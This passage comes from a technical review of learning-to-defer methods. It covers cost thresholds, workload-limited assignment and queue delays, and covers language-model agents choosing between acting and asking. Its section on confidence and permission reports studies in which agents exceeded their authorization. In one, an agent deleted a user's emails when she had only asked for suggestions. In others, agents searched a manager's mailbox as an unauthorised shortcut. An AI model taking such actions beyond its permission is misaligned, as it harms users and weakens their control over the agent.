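| Model alone, no deferral | 91.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| Decoupled loss | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| PiCCE | 85.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| Softmax variant of Cao and colleagues | 86.0 | 82.7 | 78.3 |

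The decoupled loss beat the model alone by about one point. It beat the other losses by much more, mostly because they made the system less accurate than the model alone. On CIFAR-10H, with answers from real people, the decoupled loss again did best with 5, 10 and 20 reviewers, while accuracy under the softmax variant fell from 89% to 47% as the number of reviewers grew. In a third test, on types of forest cover, the reviewers were five other models. The system was right 93.4% of the time and its own model 94.1%, so handing over cases appears to have reduced accuracy slightly.

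Under this loss, the reviewers' answers don't directly affect the model's outputs, so the model has little chance to specialise around them. This loses the intended benefit of joint training but avoids the weakness Leitão and colleagues criticised. The method still needs recorded answers from the reviewers, and it assumes that every reviewer is available whenever a case arrives.

### Choosing what a reviewer receives

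An office can also choose what information to send the reviewer with the file. Suppose an engineer's report on an owner repair costs $2 and would raise Ben's accuracy from 75% to 95%, but Ana's only from 90% to 92%.

| Who decides | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Model | $15.00 | – |
| Ana | $10.00 | $11.00 |
| Ben | $17.50 | $9.50 |

Each figure adds the fees to the expected cost of errors. Having the report changes Ben from a worse choice than the model to the best choice of all. The router must therefore find the cheapest option for each reviewer before comparing reviewers, as *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) shows.

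They also prove that an obvious way of training such a router fails. It uses one score to choose the reviewer and another to choose the information, and multiplies the two training losses. Suppose one reviewer's expected loss is 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and a second reviewer's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first reviewer without the information. But one version of the multiplied loss trains the router to prefer the reviewer with the lowest 2√(uv), where u and v are that reviewer's expected losses without and with the information. This is 0.60 for the first reviewer and 0.40 for the second, so the router picks the second. The 0.90 loss raises the first reviewer's result even though the router could avoid that loss by not providing the information.

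One method compares every option with a reference reviewer who gets no extra information. Suppose this reviewer errs on 20% of cases like the present one, and another option errs on 10% of the cases the reference reviewer gets right and 60% of those the reviewer gets wrong. That option's error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. The reference reviewer's result is available for every training case, so cases where nobody obtained the extra information still help the estimate.

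The measured gains are small. At one fee level in a fact-checking task, average cost was 0.576 with this method and 0.584 with a standard loss over every pairing of reviewer and information. In a fraud task the figures were 0.253 and 0.258. The researchers measured costs on the same development data they used to choose some of the method's settings. All the "reviewers" were models, and a person might skim or ignore a report, which would make its value harder to predict.

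### Reviewers who come and go

Reviewers work shifts, take holidays and get better or worse at their jobs. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a router that keeps learning as these changes happen. Each case arrives with a list of the reviewers on duty. The router picks one of them or answers the case itself, then receives feedback only on whether that choice was right. It excludes absent reviewers' scores from both the decision and the training step.

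The router sometimes chooses at random, because if it always picked the option that looked best, it would never detect that another reviewer had improved. On case number t, it does this with probability t^(−1/3), capped at one half, which is 10% on the thousandth case and 1% on the millionth. The random choices include the model's possible answers, so the claims office would pay or refuse some claims at random.

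Under the proof's assumptions, the average extra loss per case over the best fixed strategy in hindsight shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the number of cases, so cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many cases. The rate improves to T^(−1/2) if one option is nearly always the clear favourite.

The main experiment used 100,000 Reuters news stories on four topics. Three artificial reviewers each knew two topics and guessed on the others, and their specialities and availability changed over time. The router mostly chose reviewers who were right on the stories it sent them, and overall accuracy rose. At the end, it still made 3% of its choices at random, and its training step differed from the one in the proof. In a real office, learning this way also depends on finding out soon whether each decision was right.

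### Daily limits

If Ana is better than Ben at everything, a router that considers one case at a time sends her every case. Leitão and colleagues point out that she should instead get the cases that the other reviewers are most likely to get wrong. To find those cases, the router has to assign a whole batch together.

Suppose 24 claims for garage repairs and 16 for owner repairs arrive one day, and Ana and Ben can each review 16 claims. A review saves the expected cost of the model's errors, minus the expected cost of the reviewer's errors and the $5 fee. Ana is right on 95% of garage repairs, the model is right on 70%, and an error costs $50, so having Ana review a garage repair saves an average of (95% − 70%) × $50 − $5 = $7.50.

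| Kind of claim | Saving if Ana reviews | Saving if Ben reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Garage repairs | $7.50 | $6.50 |
| Owner repairs | $5.00 | −$2.50 |

Let v_ij be the saving if reviewer j takes claim i, let a_ij be 1 if the router makes that assignment and 0 if not, and let H_j be the reviewer's daily limit. The problem is then to

maximise Σ_i Σ_j v_ij · a_ij

subject to Σ_j a_ij ≤ 1 for every claim, and Σ_i a_ij ≤ H_j for every reviewer.

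The model decides any claim that no reviewer takes. A router that makes the most valuable assignments first gives Ana 16 garage repairs and Ben the other 8, and saves $172. The best assignment gives Ben 16 garage repairs and Ana the other 8 plus 8 owner repairs, and saves $204. Ana's lead over the model is largest on garage repairs, but Ben is almost as good at those, so her time is worth more on the owner repairs, which he can't judge well.

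A limit on time works like an extra fee. If Ana could review one more claim that day, she would take one of the owner repairs left to the model, saving the office another $5. Using one of her places therefore costs the $5 fee plus the $5 it could have saved elsewhere, or $10 in all. To justify this, she has to be more accurate than the model by 20 percentage points instead of 10. On a quiet day with places to spare, there is no extra fee, and a 10-point advantage is enough.

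*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) uses an assignment of this form to maximise the estimated chance of a right decision over each batch. The router uses the limits only when it assigns cases, so a manager can change them daily without retraining anything. The software searches for the best assignment and returns the best one found when time runs out. Running it for more than 60 seconds did not significantly improve the results.

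### How waiting changes the threshold

Some cases have to wait when they are reviewed in a daily batch or a queue. Delay can do harm, for example when a harmful post stays online until a moderator reaches it. Dang and colleagues cite Lykouris and Weng (2024), who study human review where the system's own decisions cause the delays. Each escalated case makes the cases behind it wait longer, so the router should count that added delay as well as the case's own.

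The simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and random handling times, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose one reviewer can handle 10 claims an hour on average and the router escalates n an hour. A claim then takes, on average, 1/(10 − n) hours from arrival to decision. Escalating one more claim an hour adds 10/(10 − n)² hours of delay across all the claims. If each hour of delay costs the office $0.50 and the reviewer never errs, the thresholds are as follows.

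| Claims escalated per hour | Average time to a decision | Delay added by one more claim | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 24 minutes | 89.6% |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours | 87.5% |
| 9 | 1 hour | 10 hours | 80.0% |

At nine claims an hour, the delay costs as much as the review. The router should let the model decide claims it is only 80% sure about, even though those claims would go to a reviewer on a quieter day. A fixed threshold therefore sends reviewers too few claims when the queue is empty and too many when it is long. Lowering the threshold also shortens the queue, which allows the threshold to rise again, so the office has to work out the threshold and the queue length together.

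### When reviewers have answered only some cases

An organisation may have many cases with known outcomes but few with a reviewer's answer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag suggest using a model of the reviewer to fill in the missing answers. Leitão and colleagues object that this fails if the answered cases differ from the rest, as they do when an earlier router chose which cases the reviewer saw.

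Training the model and the router separately reduces the need to invent missing reviewer answers. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) compares this approach with joint training in theory. Suppose an office has 100,000 claims with known outcomes but a reviewer's answer on only 2,000 of them. Separate training can use all 100,000 claims for the model and the 2,000 for the router, while joint training has to learn both from the 2,000.

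This advantage assumes that both sets of claims are random samples from the same source and that the type of model is flexible enough to include the best possible one. Separate training doesn't reduce the number of reviewer answers the router needs. For both methods, that number grows slightly faster than 1/ε², where ε is the permitted gap from the best possible error rate, so halving the gap takes a little over four times as many answers. Charusaie and colleagues therefore also propose choosing which cases to give the reviewer, so that fewer answers are needed to learn where that person errs.

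They also bound how much separate training can lose compared with joint training when data are unlimited. The bound uses the VC dimension, which measures a type of model's flexibility by the largest number of cases it can label in every possible way. If this is 1,000 for the model and 10 for the router, the worst-case loss is between about 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The upper figure is the router's dimension divided by the model's, so joint training can gain less when the model is more flexible relative to the router.

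### When each case has only one reviewer's answer

In most teams one person decides each case, so nobody can compare colleagues on the same cases. Alves and colleagues train a single model for the whole team, which takes a case and the identity of the person who decided it and predicts whether that person was right. If owner repairs are hard for everyone, the model can learn this from all the reviewers' records and still adjust its estimate for someone who handles them unusually well. A separate model for each person would have much less data.

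The records must include a good mixture of cases for each person. Suppose Ana has reviewed 10 garage repairs and 90 owner repairs, and Ben has reviewed 100 garage repairs. At the accuracies in the first table, Ana's overall record is 90.5% and Ben's is 93%, although she is better at both kinds of claim. A model that accounts for the kind of claim can correct for this, but it can't learn how accurate Ben is on owner repairs because he has never reviewed one. Applying Ana's 5-point drop to Ben would give an estimate of 88%, but his true accuracy is 75%. Assigning claims at random for a period would provide the missing data.

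### When the reviewers also supply the right answers

All these methods compare reviewers' decisions with known right answers. Leitão and colleagues note that in fraud detection, a company learns whether a purchase was fraudulent only if it lets the purchase through, so it cannot check whether an analyst was right to decline one. This problem is called selective labels. They describe a method by Gao and colleagues (2021) that learns from money gained and lost, counting a declined purchase as zero, but it still requires a human decision on every training case.

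Some organisations have no answers independent of their reviewers' judgements. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives the example of a company that asks a few employees to judge job applicants, trains a model on their judgements, and later defers difficult cases to the same employees. The simplest approach is to treat the majority's answer as right.

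Suppose three employees judge applicants from one group. One is always right, and the other two each toss a coin. The majority is wrong when both coins are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time, so the reliable employee agrees with the majority on 75% of applicants. Each of the other two also agrees with it 75% of the time, because their own votes count towards it. Agreement with the majority therefore gives a router no basis for preferring the employee who is always right.

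Keswani and colleagues analysed a case in which 80% of reviewers guess on one group and are perfect on the other, while the remaining 20% do the reverse. A randomly chosen reviewer is then right 60% of the time on the first group and 90% on the second. They proved that training on the system's own combined answers doesn't reduce this 30-point gap. They propose starting with outside information about which reviewers are likely to judge which cases well, such as whether a reviewer's background matches the type of case. If that information is correct, the system begins with better answers to learn from.

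### A test on fraud alerts

Alves and colleagues tested workload limits and sparse records together, using a public dataset of one million artificial bank account applications modelled on real ones. About 1.1% were fraudulent. A first model flagged suspicious applications, including either 5% or 15% of the legitimate ones. Nine artificial analysts and a second model then decided which flagged applications to reject.

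Each analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application and on the first model's score. For training, the researchers gave each alert to one randomly chosen analyst, which produced about 2,900 decisions per analyst. In the main test, each analyst and the second model had to take a tenth of the alerts. Other tests varied these shares, making 25 runs for each combination of alert rate and error costs.

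The comparison method was the one-versus-all approach, which used a separate accuracy model for each analyst. It sent each alert to the analyst with the highest score, or to the next highest if that analyst had reached their limit for the day. The table shows the average weighted total of errors per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counted as 1.

| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a wrong rejection | Reject all | Model only | Random assignment | One-versus-all | Batch assignment |
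|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.00 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.20 | 11.13 | 10.20 |
| 15% | 0.011 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.50 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.00 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Batch assignment had the lowest average cost in every row, 6% to 15% below one-versus-all, though in the first row it was not clearly better than random assignment. One-versus-all did no better than random assignment in three of the six rows, so picking the best available person for each alert can be wasted effort when everyone's time is limited.

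Alves and colleagues credit the shared model of the team's accuracy for the improvement. But their method also differs from one-versus-all by assigning the whole batch together, and the experiment didn't test the two changes separately. Both methods were about equally good at ranking each analyst's right decisions above the wrong ones, which suggests that much of the improvement may come from the batch assignment. When wrong rejections were penalized least, both methods ranked the decisions worse than chance, so any improvement in that setting probably came from choosing which alerts to leave to the second model.

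The second model could have handled any number of alerts, so the test measures how well the methods divide a fixed amount of work but doesn't show how much to automate. The costs also exclude the analysts' pay. Real analysts may be less predictable than artificial ones whose errors follow a fixed formula.

Alves and colleagues also warn that if the router gives the most skilled analyst the hardest alerts, that person's error rate rises, and a manager who compares error rates could punish the best member of the team. They suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and supply new training data as the analysts' accuracy changes.

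## Language-model agents that choose between acting and asking

The claims, scans and fraud alerts discussed so far each needed a single decision. A language-model agent works through a task in many steps, such as searching files, running code and sending messages, and it can stop to ask a person before any of them. Often the model that does the work is also the router that decides when to ask.

Small error rates build up over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. If the errors are independent and the agent never corrects one, its chance of success is

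0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818, or about 82%.

To succeed 95% of the time, it would have to be right on 99.74% of steps. Real agents may do better, because they can fix a mistake when a test fails, or worse, because an early mistake can cause errors in every later step.

A threshold applied to one step at a time doesn't account for this build-up. At the claims office's prices, $50 for an error and $5 for a review, an unreviewed step costs 50 cents on average, so no single step is worth reviewing. But the whole task has an 18% chance of failing, which costs $9.10 on average. A $5 check of the finished work would pay for itself if the reviewer caught every mistake and the agent had done nothing irreversible by then. Steps also differ in risk. If one of the 20 has a 50% chance of going wrong, the task's chance of success falls to 41%. Asking a person about that step and getting a correct answer brings it back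 to 83%.

The right answer may also depend on something the user wants but hasn't said. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that takes 30 actions on a quarterly report before finding out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Checking whether repeated answers agree would not reveal this problem if the model assumed calendar quarters every time, but the user can settle the question in a few words.

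### The implicit thresholds of eight models

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured how language models choose between carrying out a decision and escalating it. They used the cost rule for a reviewer who never errs, which sets the threshold at 1 − c/L.

The four main tasks used records of real human behaviour. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth task, about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, served as a check. The six models tested on it each escalated between 68% and 100% of the dilemmas.

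Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and a hint with an accuracy figure, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. It then made a prediction and explained it in a sentence. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The researchers sampled 250 cases for each condition, or 50 when the model reasoned at length.

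All eight models escalated less as accuracy rose. To find each model's implicit threshold, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to its escalation rates at different accuracies and took the accuracy where the line crossed 50%. The last column gives the cost ratio that would justify each threshold, calculated as 1/(1 − threshold).

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in reviews |
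|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | – |

A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line for a model's escalation rate stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy, so no cost ratio would justify it. The line is a crude summary because some models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased. But the thresholds differ greatly between models, and neither size nor model family predicts the differences. An office that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could see far fewer escalations without changing its instructions.

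The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. For example, if a model escalated 30% of cases without the hint, they looked up the accuracy at which it had escalated 30% with it. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. These errors can cancel out in an average. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition.

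### Stating costs, reasoning and fine-tuning

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to move two models to a chosen threshold. They told the models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, which makes 75% the best threshold, and they let them reason longer before answering. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower penalty.

| Model | Neither | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
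|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

More reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less often, so its choices were no better overall. When the costs were also stated, it could weigh them against the accuracy figure.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked best. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to copy the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly in 100% of cases in nearly every test, including those on film ratings, which were not in its training data.

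This score depended on the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without it, the model chose correctly about 84% of the time on hotel bookings and loans. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. When an error cost four times as much as a review, which made the exact figure matter, only 48% to 68% of its choices were right. Fine-tuning had taught the model to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own accuracy, which is the harder part for an office that has no accuracy figure to supply.

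The study did not include Claude or Gemini models, or any model as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, so their thresholds remain unknown. Each test involved a single yes-or-no decision, so the results don't show whether a model accounts for errors that build up over 20 steps.

### Asking when help would change the result

An unsure agent gains nothing from asking for help if the reply won't improve its answer. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) therefore base the choice on the value of support, which is the probability that help from a person, a database or another model would make the agent's draft answer materially better. They define the missed-support error as the share of cases where help would have mattered but the agent didn't ask. They prove that, among policies that keep this error below a chosen limit, the one that asks least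 often asks whenever the value of support is above a threshold.

For tasks with a checkable answer, their definition of the value of support counts help that corrects a wrong answer but ignores help that makes a right answer wrong. In the claims office, only the reviewer was right on 21% of owner repairs, and only the model was right on another 21%. If an agent always adopted the reviewer's decision, the value of support would be 21%, but the reviews would not reduce the number of errors. The rule is safer when the help is reliable, as when a user explains what they want.

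The agent can find out whether help would have mattered only by asking for it, so the algorithm asks about a small random share of the cases below the threshold. Suppose this share and the limit on missed support are both 10%, and the step size, which controls how fast the threshold moves, is 0.01. If a random question turns out to have helped, the algorithm lowers the threshold by 0.08, so the agent asks more often. If a question about a case above the threshold helped, the algorithm raises the threshold by only 0.001. The reduction is larger because each helpful case found at random represents about ten, nine of which the agent missed. Over a long enough run, the missed-support error stays at or near the limit even if the kinds of case change.

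Kiyani and colleagues tested this on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, plans for a household robot and mathematics problems, using three models that are now old: Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. They limited missed-support error to the level each model had when it decided for itself when to ask. Under that limit, a score learned from the text of the request needed fewer calls for help than the model's own decisions in all 12 combinations of task and model. A score based only on the model's confidence was unreliable and sometimes needed far more calls. The help came from the datasets, database queries or a stronger model, not from people.

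### Stopping partway through an answer

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats escalation as a stopping problem. A small model writes an answer one token at a time, and at each step the system either lets it continue or hands the task to a larger model. A separate estimator estimates b, the chance that the finished answer will be right, from signals such as the token probabilities so far.

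Suppose n steps remain and each costs κ. The larger model is right with probability q, handing over costs γ, and an error costs L. Finishing alone costs nκ + (1 − b)L on average, and handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L. Handing over is cheaper when

b < q − γ/L + nκ/L.

This is the threshold for a reviewer who makes mistakes, plus a term for the work saved by handing over. With the office's prices, a q of 95%, and ten steps left at 25 cents each, the threshold is 95% − 10% + 5% = 90%. With no steps left, it is 85%.

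The formula leaves out the option of taking one more step before deciding. Another step often costs little and may reveal whether the answer is going well. In Shaikh's simulation, the small model was right 60% of the time and the larger one 90%. Using the formula, the system handed over 62% of tasks at the first token and 68% in all, and was right 93.4% of the time. The best policy, calculated backwards from the last step, kept the threshold below 10% until the end and then raised it to 75%. With this policy, the system handed over only 40% of tasks, was right 96.0% of the time and cost less. These accuracies are optimistic because the larger model did equally well on easy and hard tasks.

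Shaikh also ran a test with real models, on 257 short programming tasks, but with a fixed threshold instead of the best policy. The small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, solved 62.3% of the tasks alone. Handing over 37% of them to a 7-billion-parameter version, on average 29% of the way through an answer, raised this to 74.7%. Total token use stayed about the same, because the system abandoned many failing answers early. Waiting for each complete answer before deciding used about 40% more tokens for similar accuracy. The larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one got wrong.

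If a person takes over instead of a larger model, the same comparison of costs applies, and waiting for more evidence can still be worthwhile. The method also has the same main weakness, which is that an agent won't escalate when it is confidently wrong. When Shaikh made 30% of the simulated failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%.

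Saving tokens matters much less when the agent hands over to a person, whose time usually costs far more than tokens. The better reason to stop early is that the agent's next step, such as sending a payment, may be hard to undo. A person also needs time to read the unfinished work and may not reply for hours. But a person can answer one question and let the agent carry on, whereas in Shaikh's model a handover is final.

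### Tests with unclear instructions

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask when they need information that only a person has. They took 300 programming and database tasks and created three to five gaps in each by removing details or making them ambiguous or contradictory. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who replied usefully only if the question addressed one of the gaps. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

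| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Programming, full information | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The benchmark is strict because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. An agent with an independent 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps will resolve all four only 41% of the time. The models were well below 80%. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex 14%. When Claude had only the task description and couldn't explore the database, it resolved 11%, so an agent that could ask questions only at the start would miss most of the gaps.

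Some questions are best asked early. Gulati and colleagues removed information from tasks and supplied it at set points in the agent's work. When the goal was unclear, agents succeeded on 40% of tasks without clarification, 78% when it came 10% of the way through, and 50% when it came 30% of the way through. When agents lacked information about which data to use, they succeeded on 33% of tasks without clarification, 46% when it came 10% of the way through, and 36% when it came halfway through. When it came 90% of the way through, they succeeded on 25%, worse than with no clarification. These figures come from one benchmark with at most 28 combinations of task and model for each type of missing information, so the exact timings are uncertain.

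Three models were each tested in 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude, which is too late to help much if the goal was unclear. Gulati and colleagues say GPT-5.2 asks too much, but every task had something missing, so 52% isn't obviously too high, even though some of the gaps were harmless.

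Agents seldom ask about limits that nobody has stated. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages the information it receives). The agents completed 77% of tasks with full instructions and 14% without a stated goal. When the instructions left out limits, such as which files were private, the agents completed 78% but broke the limits in 95% of runs, and no run completed the task within them. The agents weren't disobeying, because they didn't know the limits, but they could have asked. When information was unclear or missing, they asked in about 27% of runs in one harness and 9% to 11% in the others. An organisation could therefore change its escalation rate by changing the harness alone.

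### Training agents to ask

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that developers train language models mainly to answer questions, not to judge when to ask one. Prompting a model to ask may not be enough. In experiments by Li, Wu and Meng (*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, 2026), models prompted this way either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

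Li and colleagues instead trained models with two rewards. The first teaches the model what to ask, and depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the right answer. The model earns a large reward if the reply raises that probability from 20% to 80%, and nothing if it stays at 20%. The second teaches the model when to ask, by rewarding or penalizing it depending on whether the request was ambiguous.

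Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding the share of gaps it resolved and the share of its questions that were relevant. They combined the two in a harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low. An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores 14.5%. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work.

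An agent trained with another method, *CLEAT* (2026), responded to 85.6% of vague instructions with a question. It chose correctly between asking and answering for 84% of all instructions, vague and clear.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that excess questions waste the user's effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant information. Both that work and Trinh and colleagues' benchmark used simulated users. Real users may not know the answer, or may stop reading the questions carefully after the first few.

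### Confidence and permission

An agent can be sure that an action is right and still have no permission to take it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent archives and deletes some itself. She loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions. Raising the confidence threshold from 90% to 99% would not prevent this, because the agent was right about the emails. The system needs a separate check on whether the user has allowed each action, and it should ask her if the answer is no or unclear, however confident the agent is.

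Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in three harnesses that did not block the forbidden actions. The agents took at least one forbidden action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol set-up to 26.6% for one GLM 5.3 set-up. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.1% compared with 19.3%). In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary task pressures (23.5%) than when the task contained planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

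Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. Asking may not explain all of it, because the agents chose when to ask and may have done so in tasks where the limits were easier to see.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates of overstepping in a test designed to elicit it. Each of the 648 tasks offered an unauthorised shortcut, such as searching a manager's mailbox to improve a draft email. The most capable of the 13 models took a shortcut in 43% to 61% of runs, although at least one run succeeded without a shortcut on 86% of the tasks analysed. The researchers kept only tasks on which agents had taken shortcuts in trial runs, so these rates don't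 estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

In this test, models that completed more tasks also overstepped more. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs but completed only 27% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues found no such link, but their models were more alike, with three of the four completing about 95% of tasks, so a link would have been harder to detect. In either case, an organisation can't assume that a more capable agent will stay within its permissions.

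A company can also enforce permissions outside the model. In the claims office, the agent might draft any payment, while the payment software holds those above $1,000 until a person approves them. This works even when the agent is confidently wrong, but people have to review every large payment, including the obvious ones. The office also can't write a rule for every limit in advance. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that coding agents consistently overstepped when harmless but unclear instructions left them to work out which system to change or how far to go.

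## How people perform on the cases they are handed

Most routing methods estimate reviewers' accuracy from past decisions and assume it stays the same after launch. But a deferral system changes the reviewers' work. They get harder cases in a different mixture, may see the model's output, and lose the routine cases they used to practise on. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) points out that earlier studies tested their systems on old answers from people who didn't know they were part of such a system.

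### The break-even accuracy

Escalating group C, the claims office's 1,500 hardest claims, saves money only while the reviewer is right on more than 80% of them. The office's records say 85%. If the true figure after launch is q, the total cost in dollars is

20,500 + (1 − q) × 75,000.

The first number is the total with a perfect reviewer, and the second term adds the cost of the reviewer's errors.

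| Reviewer right on group C | Total cost | Compared with automating everything |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | $31,750 | $3,750 cheaper |
| 80% | $35,500 | the same |
| 75% | $39,250 | $3,750 dearer |

Each percentage point of accuracy the reviewer loses costs the office $750. The office would also end up at $39,250 if the reviewer stayed at 85% but hard claims took twice as long as ordinary ones and cost $10 each to review. Escalating group C stops saving money once a review costs more than $7.50, which could easily happen if the office based its $5 estimate on the average claim. Bondi and colleagues estimated that a difficult wildlife photograph takes five to ten seconds to judge and an easy one takes one second.

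When a router takes the reviewer's strengths into account, the reviewer's accuracy can fall further before escalation loses money. On the 900 garage repairs in group C, the reviewer is right 95% of the time, and the break-even point is still 80%. Even if accuracy fell ten points to 85%, escalating only those claims would save $2,250.

The office may not notice a fall in the reviewer's accuracy if it rechecks only a small sample of decisions. If someone rechecks 100 and finds 85 right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%. Estimating it to within 2.5 points takes about 780 rechecked decisions.

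### A queue of hard cases

Bondi and colleagues asked 198 people, recruited online, to judge whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs that the model had deferred. When told nothing about the model, they were right on 58%, whereas the volunteers who had labelled the full collection were right on 96%. The gap exaggerates the effect of hard cases, because the volunteers were different people and the researchers chose the 80 photographs so that the model was right on exactly half.

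People and the model also tended to fail on the same photographs. When people saw no prediction, they were right on 66% of the photographs the model classified correctly and 51% of those it got wrong. The model was right on 58% of the photographs it deferred. At these rates, people would be right on about 60% of the deferred photographs, which is two points better than the model, but the claims office needs a lead of 10 points.

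*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a fairer comparison. The researchers paid people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model. In the main test, 2,000 people each judged statements under five arrangements. When they received statements of every kind and no help, they judged 69% correctly overall and 64% of those the model was uncertain about. They again judged about 64% correctly when they received only statements the model was uncertain about.

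People were less accurate on average with the hard queue because its statements were harder, and the queue had little further effect on how well they judged them. But each person judged only eight statements per arrangement, so the result doesn't rule out an effect after weeks of only hard cases. It does suggest that an office can avoid much of the disappointment with its reviewers' accuracy by measuring them on the kinds of case the router will send them.

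### A changed share of positives

A router can also change how often each answer is correct among the cases a reviewer sees. Suppose that 5% of all claims are invalid but 40% of escalated claims are, and that a missing receipt is three times as common among invalid claims as among valid ones. Among all claims, a missing receipt raises the chance that a claim is invalid from 5% to about 14%. Among escalated claims, it raises the chance from 40% to 67%. A reviewer who still assumes that a missing receipt is usually harmless will pay claims that the office should refuse.

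Part of the fact-checking experiment shows how much this knowledge helps. Only 24% of the statements that GPT-4o rated as doubtful were true, compared with 65% of all statements. People who knew only the overall figure judged 61% of the doubtful statements correctly, while people who were shown the 24% figure judged 73% correctly. They saw it as the AI's assessment of the statement, but a manager could give reviewers the same information by telling them what share of their queue is true.

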